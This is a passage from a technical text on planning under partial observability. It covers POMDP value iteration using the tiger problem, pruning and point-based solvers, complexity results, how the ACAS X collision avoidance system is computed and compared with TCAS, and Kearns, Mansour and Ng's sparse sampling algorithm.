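For long horizons, Kaelbling and colleagues added a discount factor and continued the recursion with a program. The structure of the plan stopped changing at $t = 56$, and by $t = 105$ the program could no longer detect any difference between successive steps. Starting from an even belief, the plan is to listen until one side has two more readings than the other, then open the door on the side with fewer readings.

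A rough check without discounting supports this rule. Waiting for a lead of two takes 2.68 readings on average, and opening the door then gives an average reward of 6.68. The net reward for each round is 3.99 over 3.68 steps, or 1.08 per step. Waiting for a lead of three raises the reward for opening to 9.40 but takes 4.24 readings, so the net reward falls to 0.98 per step. Opening after a lead of one gives a negative net reward on average.

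An agent that follows the rule only has to count, so it doesn't need to compute beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a compact policy a plan graph. Each node contains an action, and each observation leads to another node. They also show that the graph can grow quickly when the sensor gets worse. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent has to wait for a lead of five, which makes it 96% sure.

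### Policy trees and the shape of the value function

Each row in the table of two-step plans is a policy tree. The root of a policy tree contains the first action. One branch leaves it for each observation, and each branch leads to the next action, and so on until the horizon. *Exact Belief State Planning*, another chapter of the textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues, calls such trees conditional plans and counts them. A tree with $t$ steps has $(|O|^t - 1)/(|O| - 1)$ nodes, and any action can go into any node, so the number of trees is

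$$|A|^{(|O|^t-1)/(|O|-1)}.$$

With three actions and two observations, there are 3 trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four. For ten steps the number has 489 digits.

Suppose somebody tells the agent which tree to follow and also where the tiger is. The expected total reward is then a plain number. Call it $\alpha(s)$ for state $s$. If $\alpha_o$ holds the values of the subtree that the agent follows after observation $o$, then

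$$\alpha(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_o Z(o \mid a,s')\, \alpha_o(s').$$

The list of these numbers, one for each state, is the tree's alpha vector. The table gives the alpha vectors for two steps, for example (7.35, −16.85). An agent that doesn't know the state takes the average,

$$V(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s),$$

which is linear in $b$. The tree fixes what the agent will do after each observation, so the belief affects the value only through the weights in this average.

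In the tiger problem, each tree's value plotted against $p$, from 0 to 1, is a straight line. The agent picks the tree with the highest line at its current belief, so $V_t$ is the upper edge of these lines. This edge consists of straight pieces and can only bend upwards, so $V_t$ is piecewise linear and convex. With three states, the beliefs form a triangle and each tree's value is a plane above it. The argument needs only a finite number of trees, which a finite horizon with finitely many actions and observations guarantees.

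The tiger problem's value function has three pieces with one step to go, five with two, seven with three, and five again with four. The tutorial *POMDP Value Iteration Example* works through a different two-state problem and also finds a simpler function for three steps than for two. The number of pieces can therefore shrink as the horizon grows, even though the number of possible trees grows rapidly.

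### What an observation is worth

As in the corridor, the predicted belief is the average of the beliefs that the agent may have after the observation. For a convex function, the average of the values at several points is at least as high as the value at their average. With $\bar b$ for the predicted belief, this means

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big) \;\ge\; V_{t-1}(\bar b).$$

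The difference between the two sides is the value of the observation before subtracting the penalty for making it. This value can't be negative, because an agent with a correct model can always ignore what it observes.

For the tiger agent at an even belief, this value depends strongly on how many steps are left after the reading. With one step left, the reading is worth nothing, because the beliefs 0.15 and 0.85 are both on the flat middle piece of $V_1$ and the agent will listen again whatever it hears. With two steps left, the reading raises the average value from −2 to 3.72, a gain of 5.72 against a listening penalty of 1. With three steps left, the gain is only 0.70, because the agent can collect most of the information by itself. This gain is smaller than the penalty, so the agent's value falls from 2.72 with three steps in total to 2.42 with four.

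An observation therefore has value only if it can move the agent to a different piece of the value function, where a different plan is best. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of uncertainty. Near the corners of the belief space, the agent knows the state and can choose a suitable action, but in the middle it often has to compromise.

### Pruning

Most policy trees are never worth following. For example, wherever the tiger is, listening once and then opening the door opposite the sound is worth −7.5, while listening twice is worth −2, so a planner can permanently discard the first plan.

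The planner sometimes needs two trees to rule out a third. For example, an agent with three steps could listen, ignore the result, and then follow the fourth plan in the table. This tree's alpha vector is (6.35, −17.85), and no single three-step tree beats it in both states. But at every belief, one of two other trees is at least as good, so the planner can remove this one too.

A linear programme can find such cases. For a candidate vector $\alpha$ and a set of rivals $\alpha'$, the planner looks for the belief at which the candidate has the greatest lead $\delta$:

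$$\max_{b,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s b(s)\alpha(s) \ge \sum_s b(s)\alpha'(s) + \delta \ \text{ for every rival } \alpha', \quad b(s) \ge 0, \quad \sum_s b(s) = 1.$$

If the greatest lead is zero or negative, the candidate adds nothing to the value function. Removing such vectors is called pruning.

Pruning saves the most work if the planner does it after every step. Longer trees can always do without the pruned subtrees, so the planner builds the trees for $t$ steps only from the $(t-1)$-step trees that survived. This gives $|A||V_{t-1}|^{|O|}$ candidates, where $|V_{t-1}|$ is the number of surviving vectors. For the tiger problem, there are 3 × 5² = 75 candidates for three steps instead of 2,187, and 3 × 7² = 147 for four steps instead of more than fourteen million.

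The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of observations. With five surviving vectors and fifteen observations, each action gives 5¹⁵ combinations, or about thirty billion. Spaan describes incremental pruning, which adds the observations one at a time and prunes after each addition, so it never has to build the full set of combinations. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues starts with a few trees and searches for a belief, called a witness, at which a different tree would do better. It adds one tree for each witness and stops when there are none left. Kaelbling and colleagues found the algorithm impractical for problems with more than about fifteen states and fifteen observations.

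### Point-based solvers

An exact planner computes the best action for every possible belief, but an agent that starts from a known belief will reach only some of them. Starting from 0.5, the tiger agent can reach only five beliefs within two readings: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. A point-based solver works with a limited set of beliefs, such as these five, and keeps the best alpha vector for each.

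To compute the two-step vector for $p = 0.85$, the solver first evaluates listening. A sound on the left would raise the belief to 0.97, where the best one-step action is to open the right door. A sound on the right would lower it to 0.5, where the best action is to listen again. These choices define a single tree, with the vector (7.35, −16.85). The solver also evaluates the two door-opening actions, finds that they are worse, and keeps this vector. It never constructs the other trees. Repeating this operation, called a backup, at all five beliefs gives three of the five vectors in the table. The two missing vectors matter only for beliefs below 0.02 or above 0.98, which the agent can't reach in two readings, so the solver still finds the exact three-step value of 2.72.

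In larger problems the set of beliefs is incomplete, so the result is approximate. Each vector belongs to a policy tree that the agent could follow, so the solver never overestimates the achievable value. Because each vector is a line or plane over the belief space, it also gives values for nearby beliefs that are not in the set. According to Spaan, this works well if the reachable beliefs fill only a small part of the belief space, because a moderate number of points then covers them densely enough.

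Solvers differ mainly in how they choose the beliefs. Point-based value iteration (PBVI, 2003), which made the approach popular, collects beliefs by simulation. Perseus backs up randomly chosen beliefs until every belief in its set has a value at least as high as before. HSVI and SARSOP also keep an upper bound on the value and search where the gap between the upper and lower bounds matters. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) describes both as state-of-the-art methods and notes that earlier solvers, which spread their beliefs evenly, scaled badly.

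Convexity gives the upper bound. Once the solver has computed the value at two beliefs, the value at any belief between them can't be above the straight line that connects them. With three steps to go, the value of the tiger problem is 2.72 at $p = 0.5$ and 8 at $p = 1$. The line between these points gives an upper bound of 6.42 at $p = 0.85$, where the true value is 3.42. As the solver adds beliefs, the bounds move closer together, and the gap between them limits how far its policy can be from optimal.

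SARSOP concentrates on beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to compute near-optimal policies for comparison. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) says it is usually considered the best of the solvers that plan in advance with near-optimal results, but adds that it requires an explicit model. It needs one because the backup formula for $\alpha(s)$ contains both $T$ and $Z$, whose values the solver must have for every state. *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025) rejects point-based solvers because of this requirement, since its problems have many states and each query to the model is slow.

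### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor below 1, the functions $V_t$ approach a limit $V$ as $t$ grows. This limit satisfies Bellman's equation with the same function on both sides:

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big) \Big].$$

The limit is still convex, but it may have infinitely many pieces, and then no finite set of policy trees can represent it exactly. In the discounted tiger problem, the limit has finitely many pieces.

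In practice, a planner computes $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on until successive functions differ only slightly. If they differ by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the policy that looks one step ahead with the latest function loses at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the optimal policy. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.38. A smaller $\varepsilon$ can make this bound arbitrarily small, but reaching it takes more steps and possibly more vectors.

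### How hard the problem is in general

The tiger problem is easy because so few of its trees survive pruning, but POMDPs are harder in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for finite-horizon POMDPs with the model written out as tables, deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input and no limit on time. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, although nobody has proved it.

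They also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent probably can't act optimally with polynomial time and memory during the run. The optimal policy may be too large to store or look up.

Turning a logical formula into a planning problem shows why planning is hard. Suppose the formula has many clauses and some true-or-false variables. The state contains one clause, chosen at random and hidden from the agent. At each step the agent sets the next variable and observes nothing. At the end, it receives a penalty if its choices don't satisfy the hidden clause. It can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if its choices satisfy every clause, so planning perfectly means solving the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If every second variable is instead set at random and the agent sees the result, the agent must be able to satisfy the formula however the random values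 turn out, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, use constructions of this kind to compare special cases. For exact planning with a finite horizon, the results are:

| Type of problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the state at every step | Polynomial time |
| The agent observes nothing | NP-complete |
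| The agent sees either the state or nothing, at random | NP-complete |
| Transitions and observations involve no chance | NP-complete |
| Every state sometimes reveals itself, and other observations may be noisy | PSPACE-complete |
| No restrictions | PSPACE-complete |

If the agent sees either the state or nothing, its belief depends only on the last state it saw and its actions since then, so it can store a policy as a table of moderate size. Such a table is no longer enough if the agent also gets noisy observations between those sightings. The problem is then as hard as the general one, even if the agent sees the state half of the time, whichever state it is in. This is because the agent never sees the state in some runs, and an exactly optimal policy must choose the best actions in those runs too, however rare they are.

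Finding an approximately optimal policy is also hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the optimum for every POMDP, unless P = PSPACE. For policies that use only the latest observation, with or without the time, the same holds unless P = NP. The 1987 proof ruled out only approximations with an exponentially small error. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022), later work showed that even a constant error is PSPACE-hard to guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

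Planning is even harder over an infinite horizon. Golowich and colleagues cite a result by Madani, Hanks and Condon, first published in 1999, that it is undecidable whether any policy reaches a given discounted value, meaning that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for all models. The approximation method for discounted problems still works, and a planner can use it to find the optimal value to within a millionth. But if the given value lies inside that margin, the planner can't tell whether any policy reaches it, and the same may happen at every finer margin.

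These results all concern the worst case. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms can still find good policies for many individual problems. However, a designer can't guarantee both speed and quality for every problem. They conclude that experiments may be the best way to judge an approximate planner.

### Models with informative observations

The hard constructions hide the state almost completely, so it is natural to ask whether planning becomes easier if every observation reveals something. Golowich and colleagues proved that it does, under a condition they call observability. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, let $Z_b$ and $Z_{b'}$ be the observation probabilities that follow from them. The condition requires a constant $c > 0$ with

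$$\lVert Z_b - Z_{b'} \rVert_1 \ge c\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Beliefs that differ clearly must lead to clearly different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half of the time and a random state otherwise satisfies this with $c = 0.5$. There is no condition on the transitions, which a designer often can't change, whereas better sensors are often available.

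Under this condition, an agent gradually forgets a wrong initial belief. After $k$ steps, the expected difference between the beliefs of an agent that started correctly and one that started with equal probabilities is at most $(1-c^4)^k |S|$. With $c = 0.5$ and ten states, this bound falls below 0.1 after 72 steps. A near-optimal policy therefore needs only a limited window of recent actions and observations. The running time of the resulting algorithm is

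$$H\,(|O||A|)^{C \log(|S|H/\varepsilon)/c^4},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss and $C$ is a constant. The exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is called quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Golowich and colleagues also proved that polynomial time is impossible here under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability problems.

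It isn't enough for every pair of states to look different. For example, a problem might have four states and a sensor with four readings. State 1 gives reading A or B with equal probability, state 2 gives C or D, state 3 gives A or C, and state 4 gives B or D. Any two states differ in their readings, but an agent undecided between states 1 and 2 expects the same readings as an agent undecided between 3 and 4. Golowich and colleagues show that planning can remain hard if only pairs of states are distinguishable.

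In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) replaced observability with a weaker condition. A model is $\rho$-decodable if some rule guesses the state from the latest observation correctly with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state is. The four-state sensor fails the observability test, but it is 0.5-decodable because each reading can come from only two states and the agent can toss a coin to choose between them. The tiger problem also violates observability, because what the agent hears after opening a door is useless, but a coin toss still finds the tiger half of the time.

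Their algorithm works because a long run of guesses almost certainly contains a correct one. With $\rho = 0.5$, the chance that ten guesses in a row are wrong is about one in a thousand. If the agent knew which guess was the last correct one, it could compute its belief from that state and the actions and observations since. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possibility. These probabilities and the recent history form a summary small enough for dynamic programming. The method doesn't require the agent to forget its initial belief, and Dobson and colleagues give an example in which forgetting is too slow for the earlier approach.

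Decodability is also easier to check than observability, because a linear programme finds the largest possible $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest $c$ is NP-hard. The result also covers the models of Bovy and colleagues in which observations reveal each state half of the time. Exact planning for these models is PSPACE-hard, but approximate planning takes quasipolynomial time because runs in which the state is never revealed are too rare to affect the value much.

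None of this makes the algorithm practical yet. The bound on its running time contains the factor

$$\left(\frac{C_1|A||O||S|H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho}.$$

For ten states, ten actions, ten observations, ten steps, $\rho = 0.5$ and a permitted loss of 0.1, this factor is about 10⁴⁶, even if all three constants are 1. People still use point-based solvers for problems of that size, with no guarantee on their running time.

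## Aircraft collision avoidance: a deployed system computed from explicit probabilities

Large passenger aircraft carry a device that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The current device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its intended successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table computed by dynamic programming from a probabilistic model. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the method for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the model may need as many as ten million states, far too many for an exact POMDP planner. The developers therefore solve an easier problem offline, in which the state is known, and the system accounts for uncertainty about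 the state only during flight.

Regulators have approved the airliner version, ACAS Xa, but airlines do not use it yet. The FAA's technical standard took effect in February 2020, but Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) reported that no manufacturer had applied for certification by September 2023. A European Union (2025) regulation lets large turbine aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or the current system. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that ACAS Xa was still not deployed in June 2026. A product manager at the manufacturer ACSS told AIN that present US rules require it only on aeroplanes with an entirely new type certificate, which would delay its arrival until 2035 to 2040. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, in 2027.

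A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has increased the pressure to deploy new collision avoidance equipment faster. AIN reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended ACAS X for both new and existing airliners. The collision happened below the altitude at which TCAS stops giving alerts, so the board also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could alert lower down. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that congressional leaders agreed in principle in November 2026 to require receivers for the position broadcasts of nearby aircraft, but had not yet turned the agreement into law.

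TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Many other rules compensate for sensor noise and for pilots who react differently. These rules did not cover the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed contradictory instructions from air traffic control. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that a reversed advisory to the first pilot would have prevented the collision. Engineers later added a rule for this case, but such changes are slow. The latest revision of TCAS made a small number of changes and took nearly six years, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision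 Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

### An encounter as a POMDP

The parts of the model correspond to ACAS Xa as follows.

| Part of the model | In ACAS Xa |
|---|---|
| State | Relative altitude, vertical speeds, time to closest approach, advisory now in force |
| Action | No alert; climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute; level off; maintain or limit the vertical speed |
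| Observation | Measurements of the other aircraft's position, once per second |
| Transition probabilities | Random changes in the flight paths and in the pilot's reaction time |
| Observation probabilities | Error distributions of the sensors |
| Rewards | A large penalty for a near collision, smaller ones for alerts |
| Initial belief | The first estimate from the tracking system |
| Horizon | Time to closest approach |

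A near collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Strengthening an advisory or reversing its direction carries an extra penalty, because reversals confuse pilots. The state must therefore include the current advisory so that the planner can distinguish a first alert from a reversal.

The time until closest approach sets the planning horizon. Two aircraft four nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots will meet in 40 seconds, and ACAS Xa can do little to change this time because it gives only vertical advisories. With one decision per second, it has 40 steps left, and the danger is over after the closest approach. The best action with $t$ seconds left does not depend on when the encounter began, so one table with a layer for each second covers all encounters. If either aircraft turns or changes speed, the estimated time changes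 and the system uses a different layer.

### Filling the table

To calculate the table, the developers first divide the continuous quantities into a grid. They assign a cost to each grid point at $t = 0$, which is high for a collision and zero otherwise, and then run Bellman's recursion backwards one second at a time. Since this calculation treats the state as visible, it needs no beliefs:

$$Q_{\text{MDP},t}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{\text{MDP},t-1}(s',a').$$

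In a much smaller example, a collision costs 1 and each step of climbing or descending costs 0.01. These two costs are from a teaching example in Kochenderfer's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2014), and the other figures are invented. Altitude is measured in whole levels, and the aircraft collide if they are on the same level at $t = 0$. Without an alert, our aircraft stays on its level relative to the intruder with probability 0.5 and moves one level up or down with probability 0.25 each. If it climbs, it rises by one level with probability 0.5 and by zero or two levels with probability 0.25 each. Descending works the same way downwards. The table gives the expected cost of the best action.

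| Levels from the intruder | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2600, alert | 0.0800, alert | 0.0369, alert | 0.0256, no alert |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0100, alert | 0.0125, alert | 0.0144, alert | 0.0159, alert |
| 2 | 0 | 0, no alert | 0.0025, no alert | 0.0044, no alert | 0.0059, no alert |

"Alert" means climbing if our aircraft is above the intruder and descending if it is below. If both are on the same level, it can mean either. With one step left and both on the same level, climbing fails with probability 0.25 and has an expected cost of 0.26, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing. With two steps left, the expected cost of climbing is 0.01 plus the weighted average of the costs in the next column: 0.01 + (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0) = 0.08.

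With four steps left, the best action is to alert when the aircraft are one level apart but to wait when they are on the same level, even though the danger is greater there. On the same level, waiting has an expected cost of 0.0256, compared with 0.0275 for alerting immediately. Waiting is better because our aircraft will probably drift randomly above or below the intruder in the next step, and an alert in the matching direction will then be more effective. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same gap in the alerting region of their own simplified model, and write that it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

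Aircraft are rarely on a grid point, so the program interpolates. With three steps left and our aircraft 1.4 levels above the intruder, the penalty for climbing is 0.6 times the figure for one level (0.0144) plus 0.4 times the figure for two levels (0.0106), or about 0.013. The penalty for not alerting is 0.018, so the aircraft should climb.

Kochenderfer and colleagues computed the full table in about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer. The table takes up about 300 megabytes, or roughly 30 bytes for each of ten million states, which is enough to store about seven single-precision numbers per state.

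### The QMDP approximation

In flight, the tracking system updates the belief every second and represents it by a set of weighted particles. For each action, ACAS X averages the stored values over this belief,

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a),$$

and chooses the action with the highest result. Planners call this rule the QMDP approximation.

For example, suppose three steps remain in the small model and our aircraft is one level from the intruder, but equally likely to be above or below it. Climbing has a cost of 0.0144 if our aircraft is above and 0.0563 if it is below, an average of 0.0353. Not alerting has a cost of 0.0269 in both cases. The rule therefore gives no alert, although an alert would be best in either state if the state were known. The rule selects a climb only when the probability of being above exceeds 0.70.

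The figure of 0.0269 is correct only if the agent learns the state before its next decision, because $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ includes the value of continuing with full knowledge of $s'$. An agent can never do better with less information, so QMDP's values are never lower than the true ones.

### Why QMDP never pays for information

The observation probability $Z$ does not appear in the formula for $Q_{\text{MDP}}$. If two actions have the same effect on the world and the same reward, QMDP assigns them the same value even if only one gives a useful observation. If the informative action has even a slightly lower reward, QMDP never chooses it, whatever the belief. In the tiger problem, an observation was valuable because the value function was convex. QMDP replaces the value after the next step with an average of fixed numbers, which is linear in the belief, so the gain from an observation is exactly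 zero.

The tiger problem needs one change to show this. Let the agent also have the option to wait, which costs nothing, leaves the tiger in place and gives no observation. Suppose three steps remain and the agent's belief is even. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at every step, so the two steps after the first are worth 20. QMDP therefore calculates:

- waiting: 0 + 20 = 20
- listening: −1 + 20 = 19
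- opening either door: 0.5 × (10 + 20) + 0.5 × (−100 + 20) = −25

The agent waits, which leaves its belief unchanged, so it keeps waiting and earns nothing. The best three-step policy still begins by listening twice. It now earns about 2.98 instead of 2.72, because when the first two readings conflict, the agent can wait instead of taking the penalty for a third. In the original problem, which has no wait action, QMDP does listen, but only because listening has the smallest expected penalty.

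QMDP's failure to value gathering information matters less in an aircraft because measurements arrive every second, whatever advisory is in force, and the system has no separate action like listening. QMDP also makes it easier to change sensors. The table depends on $T$ and $R$ but not on $Z$, which affects only the belief, so the system can use the same table with a better sensor. Holland and colleagues describe the surveillance part of ACAS X as "plug-and-play" and list satellite-based position reports, cameras and infrared sensors among the possible sources.

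The assumption leads to poor decisions when the uncertainty persists. Suppose the sensor in the small model fails at the decision with three steps left. At each step, QMDP still assumes that the state will be known a second later, so it waits twice and gives an alert only on the last step, for an expected cost of 0.21. Climbing immediately and continuing to climb would have an expected cost of 0.08, even though it is uncertain whether the aircraft is above or below the intruder.

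With some sensors, the quality of the information also depends on how the aircraft flies. *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues) uses an MDP for sensors that locate the intruder precisely and a POMDP for those that do not. Kochenderfer gives the example of a camera that measures only the angle to the other aircraft. A single angle does not reveal the distance, but an aircraft can estimate it by manoeuvring and watching how the angle changes. The optimised POMDP policy did this although nobody had programmed it to, whereas a QMDP policy would never manoeuvre for that purpose.

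### Comparison with TCAS

Holland and colleagues tested the safety of both systems on millions of simulated encounters, generated from a statistical model of US airspace based on nine months of radar recordings. They ran both systems on the same flight paths, with standard models of sensor noise and pilot response. Their main measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. Out of 1,000 near collisions that would happen without any system, about 36 would remain with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. These totals include near collisions caused by the advisories, for which the ratio was 1.62% with TCAS and 0.81% with ACAS X.

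The absolute figures depend heavily on the test. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had reported risk ratios of 8.96% for TCAS and 4.80% for ACAS X. The later test gave TCAS a risk ratio less than half as high, although the system had not become that much safer. The relative advantage of ACAS X is more stable. Its risk ratio was 46% lower than that of TCAS in the earlier test and 59% lower in the later one.

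Holland and colleagues counted alerts by replaying more than 100,000 encounters recorded around 21 busy US terminal areas. Their summary reports that ACAS X gave 59% fewer alerts than TCAS, although one passage gives 50%. Alerts that require a climb or descent fell by 28%. More than 80% of the TCAS alerts in these data came from normal operations, such as two aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet apart, so many were unnecessary. However, all the recorded encounters had originally triggered a TCAS alert. The sample therefore leaves out flights in which only ACAS X would have given an alert, which probably biases the comparison in its favour.

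The developers reached these results only after adjusting the costs nine times over fifteen months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The recursion had minimised the costs, but they did not yet reflect what pilots would accept. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. In the final version, reversals were about two thirds less frequent than with TCAS. Advisories to climb or descend faster than first instructed became 6% more common, because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory predicted to be safe.

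### The cost and limits of an explicit model

Engineers no longer have to write all the rules by hand, but they have to supply probabilities. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) used 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites for the model of US airspace. Two earlier models of this kind used 1,683 encounters from 12 sites and 2,387 from six. Radar data cannot directly show how pilots will respond to advisories from a new system, so the developers had to model that separately.

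The size of the table limits how much detail the state can contain. Each additional variable with ten grid values multiplies the 300 megabytes by ten, so two more variables would require 30 gigabytes. A second intruder, with 20 possible altitudes, 10 vertical speeds and 40 arrival times, would multiply the table by 8,000, to 2.4 terabytes. The developers therefore handle multiple intruders by breaking the problem into smaller parts. They also calculate separate tables for special procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, instead of adding the procedure to the state.

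A policy that is optimal for its model can still do worse than hand-written rules in situations the model leaves out. The model behind the 2012 version of ACAS X did not represent aircraft that deliberately fly side by side towards parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that ACAS X gave 38% more advisories than TCAS in these encounters.

The developers reply, in part, that TCAS also relies on a model, and a cruder one. It assumes straight flight paths and a fixed pilot response, and the Überlingen collision happened when a pilot did not behave as assumed. ACAS X gives some probability to many different reaction times, so its model allows for a late response. The first versions of the method also assumed a fixed pilot response. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer concede that optimising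 for a pilot who always responds in the same way can reduce safety when a real pilot does not, so they model the response as random.

The developers also test the table with more than one model. They measure safety on encounters from a more detailed model than the one used to compute the table, and they repeated the check with a European model. They also used recorded flights and deliberately difficult encounters originally designed for testing TCAS. If a test reveals a fault, they can change the model or the costs and recalculate the table in minutes, and an aircraft can load the new table without any change to its program.

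These tests guard against errors in the model behind the table, but not errors that the test models share. Holland and colleagues assumed the standard pilot response in their safety results, and left tests with other pilot models and further trials with human pilots for later work.

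## Sparse sampling: planning when only a simulator is available

The developers of ACAS X had to calculate values for millions of states, using the transition probabilities from each one. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a planner needs neither a table of values nor the transition probabilities. Their algorithm takes the current state, calls a simulator to sample what might happen next, and returns a near-optimal action. After the agent acts, the algorithm starts again from the new state. The time per decision doesn't depend on the number of states, which can be infinite, but it grows exponentially with the horizon.

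The sparse sampling algorithm dates from 1999. Earlier methods could already work from sampled transitions instead of explicit probabilities, but their running time typically grew with the number of states. The basic algorithm assumes that the agent sees the state. Hidden states require a different method, which the same three researchers also developed.

### What a simulator allows

Simulators differ in where they let the planner start.

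| Type of access | Where a simulated step can start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Any state the planner names | A program that takes the state as an input |
| Local | The initial state, or any state the simulator has already returned | A video game with save points |
| Restart only | The initial state, and then wherever the last step ended | A video game without save points |
| Single run | Only where the last step ended | A real boiler |

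The first two names come from RL Theory's lecture notes *Online Planning*, which call the third type online access. According to the notes, programmers can usually add local access to an existing simulator easily by saving its internal state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also considers simulators that can start from a fixed random selection of states, spread widely over the problem, but don't let the planner choose among them. Local access is common in practice. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the AlphaGo family of game-playing programs uses it during both training and play.

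An agent limited to a single run can't go back after a bad action and try another, so it has to explore carefully. A simulator with local or global access removes this difficulty by letting the planner try every action from the same state. Sparse sampling needs only local access because it never queries a state that the simulator hasn't already returned.

### The algorithm

The planner simulates each action $C$ times from the current state and does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth $H$. It then works back up, averaging over samples and choosing the best action at each state.

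```
estimate_Q(s, t):
    for each action a:
        total = 0
        repeat C times:
            s', r = G(s, a)
            total = total + r + γ * estimate_V(s', t - 1)
        Q[a] = total / C
    return Q

estimate_V(s, t):
    if t = 0: return 0
    return the largest entry of estimate_Q(s, t)

choose_action(s):
    return the action with the largest entry in estimate_Q(s, H)
```

This is Bellman's recursion with one change. The exact recursion for a visible state contains the sum $\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s')$, which is the expected value of the next state. The algorithm estimates it with an average over sampled next states $s'_1, \dots, s'_C$:

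$$\hat Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{t-1}(s'_i), \qquad \hat V_t(s) = \max_a \hat Q_t(s,a), \qquad \hat V_0 = 0.$$

The probabilities $T$ have disappeared from the formula because likely states simply turn up more often in the sample.

Suppose the household with the old boiler could see the boiler's condition. The boiler is sound, two weeks remain, and the planner uses $C = 3$ samples without discounting. Running the boiler earns 10 now, and next week it earns 10 if the boiler is still sound or 2 if it has worn out. The true value of running it is 19.2. The planner's three samples will most likely all be sound, making the estimate 20. If one is worn, the estimate is 17.3. If all three are worn, the estimate is 12, which is still higher than the 9 for inspecting first or the −5 for repairing, so the planner always chooses the right action even when its estimate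 is poor.

Kearns and colleagues stress that a small sample can describe the distribution of next states very badly and still give a good estimate of their average value. If an action leads to any of a million states with equal probability, 185 samples leave at least 999,815 of them unseen. The samples give almost no information about the probability of any particular state, but the planner doesn't require those probabilities.

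### Why the error stays under control

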